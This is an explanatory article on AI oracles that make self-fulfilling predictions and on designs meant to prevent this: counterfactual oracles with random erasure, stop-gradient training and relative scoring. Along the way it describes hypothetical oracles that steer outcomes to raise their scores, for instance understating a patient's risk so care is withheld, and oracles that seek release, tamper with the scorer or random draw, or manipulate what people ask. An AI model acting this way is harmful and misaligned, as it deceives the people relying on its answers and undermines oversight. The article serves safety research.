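# Oracles that cannot make self-fulfilling predictions, and what they give up

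## What is a self-fulfilling forecast, and why try to rule it out?

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true at least partly because someone announced it. For example, a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the run happens. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and machine-learning researchers now use "performative prediction" for any prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. The subject matters in AI safety because one proposal for making powerful AI systems less dangerous is to build only oracles, systems whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that this proposal leaves a gap, because an oracle sealed off perfectly in every other respect still affects the world through its answers.

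*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) explains that a prediction can fulfill itself only if someone finds it credible and relies on it, and if the outcome is of a kind that responds. Its main illustration is a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. Teachers were told that certain pupils were about to "bloom" intellectually, but the experimenters had picked the names, about a fifth of the children, at random. Eight months later those children showed larger gains in IQ than their classmates, presumably because the teachers had treated them differently. Credit scores can have a similar effect in the other direction, since a poor score raises the cost of borrowing, which makes default more likely. King and Mertens worry about such cases partly because a prediction that comes true attracts little scrutiny,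 as when a lender sees a default and concludes that the score was right.

A forecast can gain accuracy without containing any information. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people one box that always held a dollar and another that held three dollars only if an AI system had predicted that they would take it alone. In one experiment, 201 people chose five times each. The predictions were fake and never changed, with some participants always assigned "one box" and the others always "both boxes". Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behavior. An observer who saw only the hit rate would have thought that the predictor was improving. Some of the rise may be ordinary learning, since a constant prediction of "both boxes" left the second box empty every time.

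### Reaction functions and self-consistent forecasts

Suppose 100 residents of a town can each join a shared project. Joining costs 1. If at least 60 join, the project works and pays 3 to each resident who joined, a net gain of 2. If fewer join, the project fails and each joiner loses 1. With no forecast, 30 residents join and the project fails. Now suppose an oracle that everyone trusts announces a forecast of the turnout. If the forecast is well above 60, everyone joins because joining looks like a safe gain, and if it is well below 60, no one joins.

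The reaction function is the rule *f* that gives the outcome, or its probability, for each forecast the oracle might announce. In the town, *f*(90) = 100 and *f*(20) = 0. The no-forecast baseline, the outcome if nobody reads a forecast, is 30. Announcing 30 gives *f*(30) = 0, because 30 is well below 60. A forecast *p* is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still right after people have read it. Here the self-consistent forecasts are 0 and 100. A forecast very close to 60 might also be self-consistent if the residents' response changed gradually there, but a few people changing their minds would push turnout to 0 or 100. The residents are playing a coordination game, in which there are several stable outcomes and each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

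A self-consistent forecast is not always self-fulfilling. For example, a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is still right after people have read it, but reading it did not make the sun rise. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022).

Does a self-consistent forecast always exist? *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. One source of such doubts was an infinite regress, which *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes: the forecaster allows for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and so on. In a toy example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit, once the forecast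 is public, equals 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the profit would otherwise have been 6, announcing 6 produces 7.8, announcing 7.8 produces 8.88, and announcing 8.88 produces about 9.53. The corrections shrink, and the forecasts approach 10.5, which produces a profit of exactly 10.5 when announced.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction function is continuous and bounded, as Palacio-Vera (2023) summarizes the result in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Herbert Simon did the same for election forecasts in a paper that year. For a single probability, a graph of the outcome's probability against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree.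 To find that point, Palacio-Vera notes, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

If the reaction function has a jump, there may also be no self-consistent forecast. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but with a forecast of 20% the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,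 Social Events*, shows that if forecasts only have to match outcomes on average, a forecaster who may randomize can find suitable ones efficiently despite such jumps. In the hospital, this would mean forecasting 70% five times in seven and slightly more than 70% the rest of the time. Perdomo adds that such forecasts can still be useless, explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

In practice the more common difficulty is having too many self-consistent forecasts, which is the concern of Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example in which announcing a probability *p* of a run produces a run with probability

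*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, produce the same probability when announced. The middle one is unstable. Announcing 0.7 produces 0.718 and announcing 0.3 produces 0.246, so repeatedly correcting the forecast moves it away from 0.6 and toward 0.9 or 0.1. Situations like this arise among people Palacio-Vera calls "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors and the residents of the town. Drivers are closer to his "hermits", who do the opposite. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system names the fastest way home from a concert, and enough drivers may take it to make it slow.

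### How a score for accuracy can reward steering

A natural way to get honest answers from an oracle is to reward accuracy. A scoring rule awards points based on the forecast and the outcome. It is called proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, provided the forecast cannot change the outcome. A standard example is the Brier score, which in one common form is 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the announced probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of rain is 30%, announcing 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while announcing 0.1 or 0.5 scores only 0.75.

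When the true probability is *q*, the expected Brier score works out as

1 − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*).

The first deduction is for inaccuracy, and an honest forecast brings it to zero. The second is for the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest for a coin toss and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A weather forecaster cannot change that uncertainty. Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that no forecaster can, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

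When an oracle's answers influence people, *q* depends on the forecast and becomes *f*(*p*). The forecast then affects both deductions, and one that makes the event more certain can score better than an honest one. Applying the Brier score to the bank-run example gives the following.

| Announced probability of a run | Probability that results | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
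| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

Announcing that a run is certain gets the best score, even though a run then follows with a probability of only 94.6%. The forecast loses less from this inaccuracy than it gains from making the bank more predictable. The guarantee of the proper scoring rule therefore fails in two ways. The rule gives different scores to self-consistent forecasts that are equally honest (0.6 scores lower than 0.9), and it ranks a false forecast above all of them.

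Switching to a different proper scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest forecast is best, some reaction function has a single self-consistent forecast that does not get the top score. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, using the Brier score. The best-scoring forecast was, on average, a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that makes this error as small as one likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously from one probability to another, and where several self-consistent forecasts exist, it still favors the highest or the lowest. Such rules are unavailable for questions with three or more outcomes.

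Treutlein and colleagues compare the oracle to a trader who holds many contracts that pay out if a certain candidate wins an election. It can make sense for the trader to buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes the candidate look stronger and so raises the value of the contracts the trader already holds.

The hospital example shows the harm this could do. The forecast with the best expected score is a 70% chance of death, which is just low enough that the hospital withholds the extra care. The patient then has a 90% chance of dying, and the expected Brier score is 0.87. Any forecast high enough to trigger the care has an expected score below 0.6. An oracle that maximized its expected score would therefore understate the risk of death by 20 percentage points and lead the hospital to withhold care that could have saved the patient.

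An oracle could come to steer outcomes even if its developer didn't set out to reward influence. Hudson lists several ways this could happen. For example, a model might search through possible answers for the one with the highest expected score, or competition might favor whichever models turned out to be accurate after release. An oracle trained on accuracy won't necessarily steer, however. A model that learns only from historical records has never been rewarded for changing anything, although Hudson counts moving from such records to a setting where answers affect outcomes as another source of risk.

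People also disagree about what is wrong with self-fulfilling forecasts. Heitzig sees the danger in the oracle's discretion to pick among several self-consistent answers, because a capable system could choose the one whose outcome suits it. Heitzig considers it a mistake to treat influence itself as the defect, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what it tells them. In the town example, if the question is whether the project will succeed, the answers 0 and 1 both come true and earn a perfect Brier score of 1, even though 0 leaves the residents with nothing and 1 leaves them 200 better off in total.

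### Three meanings of removal

"Removing self-fulfilment" can mean stopping the oracle's answer from affecting the world, removing the oracle's incentive to exploit such effects, or asking it to predict a quantity that doesn't depend on its answer.

Only silence removes an oracle's effect on the world, because people who read an answer and rely on it may change their behavior, whatever the designers intended. Hiding a prediction is not always enough, because believing that one exists can also change what people do. In the first of Naito and Shirado's experiments, nobody saw the prediction before choosing, but 41 of 100 participants gave up a guaranteed dollar when they believed that an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the contents of the box.

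A no-influence objective removes the reason to exploit the effect by giving the system no credit in training for the effects of its own answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a version of this called consequence-invariant training for a planned system, the Scientist AI. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers never select it based on the effects of its released answers. It may still forecast how people will respond to an answer. If such a system told the town to expect 100 joiners, all 100 would still join, but nothing in training would have favored that answer because of its results. Something must still decide between 0 and 100, and Bengio and colleagues assign that decision to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit.

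To make the predicted quantity independent of the answer, we have to change the question. A counterfactual oracle, for example, is rewarded only for predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. For the town, that quantity is 30 whatever the oracle answers, so a proper scoring rule works again. Boeken and colleagues get similar independence by using conditional forecasts. In their simplified epidemic, a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few leads it to do nothing, so no single forecast can be right. But it can be right to forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. However, they also prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward false conditional forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which condition occurs.

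An answer about an independent quantity still affects the people who read it. If the town's newspaper prints the counterfactual oracle's figure of 30 and residents take it as a forecast of the actual turnout, nobody joins.

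## How does an oracle learn from answers nobody reads?

When the counterfactual oracle answers 30 for the town, it is predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. People usually do read its answers, so to learn to make this prediction it needs real cases in which nobody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke create such cases at random and reward the oracle only for its answers in those cases.

The design deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward. A reward-maximizing oracle would give that answer. If its operators switched it off before anyone read the answer, it would gain nothing by escaping, but it would also have no reason to answer well. The oracle therefore needs a reward for accuracy that it can earn only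 when nobody reads its answer.

### From question to score

The user asks for the value of a measurable quantity *F*, such as the number of residents who will join the project, and names the source that will settle the question. The oracle gives an answer *o*. A random device then decides, with a small fixed probability, whether an erasure event *E* occurs. If *E* does not occur, the oracle gets zero reward and the operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer. If *E* occurs, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, looks up the final value and gives the oracle a reward based on a proper scoring rule *S*.

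The whole reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value and ε for the probability of erasure, the expected reward is

ε · 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*) + (1 − ε) · 0.

The second term is zero for every answer, and ε multiplies every answer's score by the same amount, so neither affects which answer is best. The oracle therefore only has to maximize its expected score given *E*. When *E* happens, nobody reads *o*, so *F* cannot depend on it, and this is the condition under which a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. The best answer is *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

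With squared error as the penalty, for example, the expected score given *E* is

−(*o* − 𝔼(*F* | *E*))² − Var(*F* | *E*).

The last term is the variance of the outcome, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Since this variance is now the same for every answer, the oracle can improve its score only by being accurate.

Giving read answers zero reward matters as much as hiding some answers. Suppose the town's oracle loses points equal to its squared error, and the device hides 1% of its answers. If read answers also counted, the oracle would lose an average of 891 points by announcing 30, because residents would read that answer 99% of the time and nobody would join. It would lose an average of only 9 points by announcing 0 and 49 by announcing 100. When read answers always earn zero, those two averages stay the same, but the oracle loses nothing by announcing 30.

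The oracle must also have no influence over the random device. Under a penalty like this one, the best possible score is zero, so an oracle that is unsure of the outcome scores better on average when people read its answer. It would therefore gain by tampering with the draw.

With another version of the reward, users can ask for the most likely value of a quantity and the probability of that value, instead of an average. An honest probability *o* earns *g*(*o*) on average, where *g*(*o*) increases with *o*. If *g*(*o*) = *o*², naming a value that has a 50% chance earns an average of 0.25 and naming one that has a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely value. Answers can be any length, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to choose from a short list.

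### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on 26 fictional companies, whose baseline profits, without a published forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. Their oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company as input, forecast its profit, and learned only from erased forecasts. If people read the forecast, the profit was 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast, as in the earlier toy example.

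The oracle's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on forecasts that people read did not. For the company with a baseline of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6 and the profit becomes 7.8, while the self-consistent forecast is 10.5. In general, for a baseline of *b*, the oracle forecasts *b*, the profit is 1.3*b*, and the self-consistent forecast, which solves *p* = 0.7*b* + 0.6*p*, is 1.75*b*. For the most profitable company, these figures are 25, 32.5 and 43.75. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error on read forecasts settles at about 19, and more training cannot reduce it.

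The forecasts are still useful for comparing companies, since each company's profit is 1.3 times its forecast. Someone who knew that factor could privately work out the profit, but publishing the corrected figure would change the profit again. A network that learned from published forecasts instead would drift toward self-consistent forecasts.

The experiment shows clearly what this kind of oracle learns to predict. It is weak evidence about safety, because a network this simple could not plan to influence anyone.

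### Other ways to leave the answer unread

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains why the design removes the incentive to steer, using diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An ordinary question-answering system can steer the world because people read its answer and act on it, so one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world. The system has an incentive to steer because the outcome determines whether its answer was right, so another arrow runs from the state of the world to the reward.

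A biased coin toss puts the counterfactual oracle in one of two modes. In read mode, people see the answer and the reward is always zero, so the causal diagram has no arrows leading to the reward. In reward mode, nobody sees the answer, so the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the ability to influence the world through its answer and an incentive to do so.

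Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, combine the two cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. They also point out that such a diagram is accurate only if it has the causal relationships right. If a hidden answer can affect the outcome in a way the diagram leaves out, the argument fails.

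In machine learning terms, an erasure event is a training example. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes an oracle that keeps learning while it is in use. A random draw decides which questions it learns from, and the correct answers come from a process that its output cannot affect. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* makes a similar proposal for systems that try to do what a human evaluator would rate highly. The draw takes place after the system has responded. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot distinguish training cases from other cases, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. Training on an archive offers no such guarantee, because the world changes and the archive may contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. For the counterfactual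 oracle, the guarantee means that the answers people read are as good as the ones nobody reads, though they are still predictions of what would happen if nobody read them.

Christiano also asked whether the oracle needed a reward function at all. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it did not. A system that predicts the next item in a series of observations can serve as the oracle if a special message in the series marks each erasure and the system always predicts as though that message had just appeared. People can also compare its predictions with and without the message to estimate how far a forecast could influence the outcome. For the company with a baseline of 6, the prediction would be 6 with the message and 10.5 without it. But this comparison requires someone to obtain the self-consistent forecast that the design was meant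 to avoid, although nobody has to publish it.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) confines erasure to a model of the world. The system learns the model from its records, then makes an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would be the best prediction in that copy and displays it on the real screen. Users never lose an answer this way, but the system has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen without ever having observed such a response.

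Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a kind of exploration, which supplies this missing experience. The system could instead learn from past occasions when people received an answer to a different question, provided that answer told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would have. Such occasions are hard to find, since a forecast about one bank, for example, may tell depositors something about another.

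Developers could try taking a large model that has already learned to predict text and describing, in its input, a world where nobody reads its answer. Simply telling the model that people had ignored a powerful predictor would be risky. People are unlikely to do that, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI system, and predict what that system would write. Hubinger and colleagues (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023) think it would be better for people to commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a quantum random number generator produces a certain number. Developers would then include in the input that this number had come up.

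This works only if the model believes that the number was random. Suppose the number comes up once in 1,000 draws, and the model initially sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that a deceptive system is in place that would always display it. Once the number has appeared, that probability rises to about 1 in 11. If the number comes up once in 10 draws, the probability rises only to about 1 in 1,000. Erasing answers more often therefore gives the model less reason to suspect deception when it sees the number, but it leaves people fewer answers to read.

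Hubinger and colleagues, who are generally pessimistic about the method, add that people in the predicted world who saw such an unlikely event might conclude that they were living in a simulation and change their behavior. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is less exposed to these problems because some of its answers actually go unread and its score depends on what people did next.

### What can be scored, and at what cost

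The automatic system can score an answer only if the question has a precise answer and a source to settle it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer this usefully only if doctors still test the treatment when the forecast is erased before anyone sees it. If they drop the treatment whenever the forecast is erased, there is no outcome to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that the quality of the answers people read depends on "how well calibrated the Oracle's reward is" when an answer goes unread.

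Questions about the distant future are also a problem. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that, for question-answering systems in general, someone who asks how to give the Earth a healthy climate in 100 years would have to wait a century to score the answer.

A second drawback is the small amount of training data. If the device hides 1% of answers, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein note that such training can be slow and expensive, and that it gives up opportunities to learn from the answers people do read. Hiding answers more often would speed up learning, but people would more often have to decide without the oracle's help.

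Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a partial remedy, which is to allow many questions in a single erasure event and make the reward the sum of the scores. Christiano expects that a sophisticated learner could get most of what it needs from unlabeled data, so having few scored cases would not make the approach unworkable. Neither remedy helps much when circumstances change suddenly. Dai warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, and possibly harmfully, while it adjusts.

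It also matters how else the imagined world, where nobody reads the answer, differs from ours. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the oracle exists and people have consulted it, but this particular answer is missing. Hudson and Treutlein consider a world in which the oracle does not exist at all. People there would have a strong incentive to build one and ask it the same question, so the original problem would return. Making oracles impossible in the imagined world prevents this, but that world may be too different from ours to be informative. They suggest that predictions about a world without AI systems might contain useful research on making AI safe, but would not contain good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It is also unclear how to train such an oracle, since there are no real cases from such a world to learn from.

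They also suggest imagining that a simpler oracle, which always gives the same forecast, has taken the oracle's place. For the company with a baseline of 6, suppose the simple oracle always forecasts 5. The counterfactual oracle then predicts a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. This figure doesn't depend on the counterfactual oracle's own answer, and it describes a world in which people do receive forecasts. But someone has to choose the 5, and a different choice would give a different prediction. Changing the imagined world also doesn't address Heitzig's objection that any such answer describes the wrong world once people have read it.

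### When people read another oracle's answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the device hides the first oracle's answer. The first oracle's best answer is still 𝔼(*F* | *E*₁), where *E*₁ is the erasure of its own answer, but that value now includes the effects of the second oracle's forecast. The users wanted 𝔼(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expected value when nobody reads either answer. In the company example, if the second oracle predicts 6 and people read it, the profit is 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict 7.8.

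Hudson and Treutlein extend the problem to competing developers. OpenAI and DeepMind might each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but people will still read the other oracle's answer.

In the company example, suppose that when one forecast is hidden, the public reads the other and the profit responds to it. If both oracles start at 6, each learns from the effects of the other's forecast, and they climb toward the self-consistent 10.5, even though neither has ever been rewarded for an answer that people read. In this case the published forecasts become more accurate. In the town example, two such oracles could both settle on 0 or both on 100, and each would be right given the other's answer. If both started from the baseline of 30, they would move to 0.

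The same thing can happen within one organization. Hudson and Treutlein expect that operators whose answer is hidden will rephrase the question or break it into parts. If they read any of the replies, those replies can leak information about the hidden answer, and the oracle then learns from a world that its own predictions have influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle would have to cover these questions too, while the outcome remains open.

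As a possible solution, a reader of Dai's post suggested that all the developers use the same random draw. If two oracles each hide 1% of their answers independently, people can still read one oracle's answer 99% of the time that the other's is hidden. Both answers are hidden only once in 10,000 questions. With a shared draw, both are hidden once in 100 questions, and the oracles learn only from cases in which people have read neither. This would require competitors to cooperate and to agree on which questions are the same. It also wouldn't cover other influential forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein mention automated trading systems that may have contributed to market crashes, and people can start asset bubbles without machines.

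Hubinger and colleagues also consider a case where a second AI system predicts what the first would have said. People can then learn about the first system's answer through the second, even if the first answer is hidden. They conclude that there seems to be no clean way for a model to ignore every situation of this kind, and that it would probably have to predict a world with no powerful AI systems at all. Hudson and Treutlein reach a similar conclusion and say that nobody currently knows how to train a model to do this.

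### What the reward leaves undetermined

The derivation of 𝔼(*F* | *E*) shows which answer earns the most when an erasure occurs. It doesn't show that a network trained on those rewards will work as its designers hope, because networks with different internal goals can give the same answers in every scored case. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its answers without considering their effects. They argue that having an oracle predict a world where nobody reads its answer makes it safer only insofar as this makes it consequence-blind. Someone asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could make predictions about such a world while shaping them to influence the real one.

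The oracle might have a reason to do this if it had learned to pursue accuracy over many questions. People read most of its answers, and what they read affects what they ask next. An oracle that maximized its total score could benefit from prompting people to ask many easy questions quickly, and one that minimized its total error could benefit from discouraging questions altogether. Withholding the reward for the current answer would not remove either motive. A "myopic" oracle, which considers only the current question, would have no such motive, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument depends on the oracle being myopic.

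In the discussion of his post, Dai argued that gradient descent, the usual training method, should favor a myopic oracle. At each step, it adjusts the network to reduce its error on the current question, so it should weaken any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for an advantage later. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to optimize performance within a single episode, at least roughly. Hubinger was less confident, because a network that looks beyond the current question might be easier for training to find, and methods that compare whole models over many episodes directly reward looking ahead.

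In the same discussion, Alex Turner raised a different objection, that the automatic scorer is a physical machine and a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Dai first replied that the oracle's output could sit in protected storage until a very simple program compared it with the correct answer, which would leave little to attack. Christiano thought that gradient descent would not reward tampering, and that the real question was what goal the trained network would have.

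Dai later decided that this was harder than he had first thought. A network that optimizes for closeness to the correct answer behaves the same as one that optimizes for a good reading from the scorer, as long as no tampering occurs. Even the first kind could act to make the correct answer match its prediction. The designers need a network that acts as if it had no influence on the correct answer, even if it does, which Dai described as a rather unnatural kind of system for training to produce. Telling these networks apart might require looking at how they work internally.

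Hudson and Treutlein make a related distinction between two kinds of counterfactual oracle. One has an accurate picture of the world, including the fact that people read its answers, but its goal is only to predict what would happen if they didn't. The other has a picture of the world that leaves this fact out. Random erasure is a plausible way to train the first kind. The second would be safer, but developers would have to find and remove the knowledge that people read its answers from the network, or keep every clue to it out of the training data. Even the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough of a clue.

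Hudson and Treutlein think that training may favor a network that reports its honest probability estimates over one that maximizes its expected score. The honest network only needs to calculate its estimates, whereas the other must also work out which report would score best, and this extra work doesn't improve its score during training. If a score-maximizing network later faced a question with two self-consistent forecasts, 80% and 30%, it would choose 80%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.84 compared with 0.79. The honest network would not favor either forecast, so something else would have to determine which one it gave.

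*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies how to train a system to report what it believes about facts that its users cannot observe. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An oracle that learns from erased answers receives this kind of feedback, so its training cannot guarantee honesty. Such training could still succeed in most cases, and the paper also shows that correct feedback gives a system an incentive to answer honestly under certain circumstances.

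## Can training remove the incentive to influence without hiding answers?

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence events because it gets no reward for answers that people read, but it also learns nothing from those answers. Other designs let people read every answer and try to remove the incentive through training. Not deliberately rewarding influence isn't enough, because an oracle could come to seek influence without anyone intending it.

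### How an oracle could come to seek influence

Hudson describes four ways this could happen. In the most direct, a model that knows how people will respond searches for the forecast with the highest expected score. A developer might build in such a search, or the model might learn to do it.

Selection between models can have the same effect even if none of them searches. In population-based training, developers train many copies of a model side by side and regularly replace the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Suppose three copies each advise a bank like the one in the bank-run example, and they announce probabilities of a run of 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The copy that announces 1 gets the best expected Brier score and survives, although it never compared its options and may contain no information about its effect on depositors. Hudson takes this concern from a 2020 paper by Krueger,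 Maharaj and Leike on hidden incentives for a learner to shift its own data. Economic competition could work the same way if customers moved to whichever oracle had the best record.

An oracle could also start to influence outcomes because of how it generalizes from its training. Forecasts can't change historical records, so a model trained only on those records might have learned either to answer honestly or to maximize its score, and the difference would appear only once people read its answers.

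Finally, developers might create powerful models without gradient descent. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps whatever scores well, even forecasts that do so because they influenced the outcome. Hudson offers all four routes as theoretical possibilities.

### The stop-gradient

Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the expected score for announcing *p* when the event has probability *q*. If people react to the forecast, *q* is *f*(*p*), and an oracle that gets credit for all its effects maximizes *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)). With the Brier score, a small increase in *p* changes this quantity at the rate

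2(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1),

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term rewards moving the forecast closer to the probability that results from it, and the second rewards moving that probability. A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training software to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the network. Applied to *f*(*p*), it deletes the second term, so the learner gets no credit for the path from its answer to the outcome.

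In the bank-run example, the first term is zero at the self-consistent forecast of 0.9, but the second is 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Training that includes both terms therefore pushes the forecast from 0.9 toward 1, the false forecast with the best score. With a stop-gradient, the forecast can stay at 0.9.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), Treutlein and Hudson prove a general version of this. They call a forecast *p*₀ stable if no other forecast would score better against *f*(*p*₀), the probability that results from forecasting *p*₀. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, meaning *p*₀ = *f*(*p*₀).

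Developers may already be using a stop-gradient without having decided to. In ordinary supervised learning, the system makes a forecast, the event happens or doesn't, and the software treats the result as a fixed number, 1 or 0. With the Brier score, it adjusts the forecast in proportion to 2(*y* − *p*). At a forecast of 0.9, that quantity is +0.2 nine times in ten and −1.8 one time in ten, which averages to zero. If the developers instead used a standard reinforcement learning method, in which the oracle tries different forecasts and repeats those that scored well, the second term would return. The same questions and scoring rule would lead toward 1 instead of 0.9.

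### Self-fulfilling forecasts remain

A stop-gradient removes the incentive to exploit influence, but the resulting forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. In the bank-run example, training moves away from the unstable forecast of 0.6, just as repeated corrections did, so whether the bank probably fails or probably survives depends on where training starts.

With small enough steps, training settles on a nearby self-consistent forecast if the slope of the reaction function there is less than 1. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1, 0.64 at 0.9 and about 1.2 at 0.6, so training moves away from 0.6. The size of the steps matters when people do the opposite of what the forecast suggests. Suppose drivers avoid a road so eagerly that a forecast *p* of a traffic jam produces one with probability 1.25 − 1.5*p*, kept between 0 and 1. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5. If each new forecast equals the last result,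 a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.35, then 0.725, then about 0.16, and soon the forecasts swing between 0 and 1. If each new forecast moves only a tenth of the way toward the last result, the sequence starts 0.6, 0.575, 0.556 and approaches 0.5.

Treutlein and Hudson also describe a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses a forecast to match the oracle's beliefs about the world, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. The forecast is self-consistent exactly when neither part can gain by changing only its own move. But if the forecasting part moves first and anticipates how the other will adjust, it again maximizes *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)).

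Traders in a prediction market also have little incentive to influence the outcome if each has little influence on the price. Suppose the probability of the event rises one for one with the market's forecast, which is an average of the traders' forecasts weighted by their capital. Under the Brier score, a trader with 1% of the capital will misreport by at most half a percentage point. The market's forecast is close to self-consistent if every trader holds a small share of the capital. It may be wrong if one trader holds a large share, and the small traders' forecasts are more accurate than the market's in that case.

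Treutlein and Hudson see two advantages in stop-gradient training. The oracle reports its real estimate, which people can use to make decisions, and nothing optimizes the choice between self-consistent forecasts. The second advantage is reassuring if there is only one such forecast and it is safe, or if one picked more or less at random would probably be safe. They still think the safest oracle would predict only things it cannot influence, because a system that looks for a forecast that will come true may end up shaping the world to find one.

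The other routes to influence also remain open. If developers search over training methods and keep the one whose oracle has the best total score, the search rewards influence, so it would select a method without the stop-gradient. Even if training sets the right incentives on every example, the finished model may pursue a different objective on new questions. However, Treutlein and Hudson think a model trained on historical data may never learn to optimize outcomes.

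### Scoring oracles against each other

Another approach is to change the score so that an oracle can't raise it by influencing the outcome. Hudson has several oracles answer the same question and gives each one its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If one oracle makes the outcome more predictable, the others also become more accurate, and the gain cancels out.

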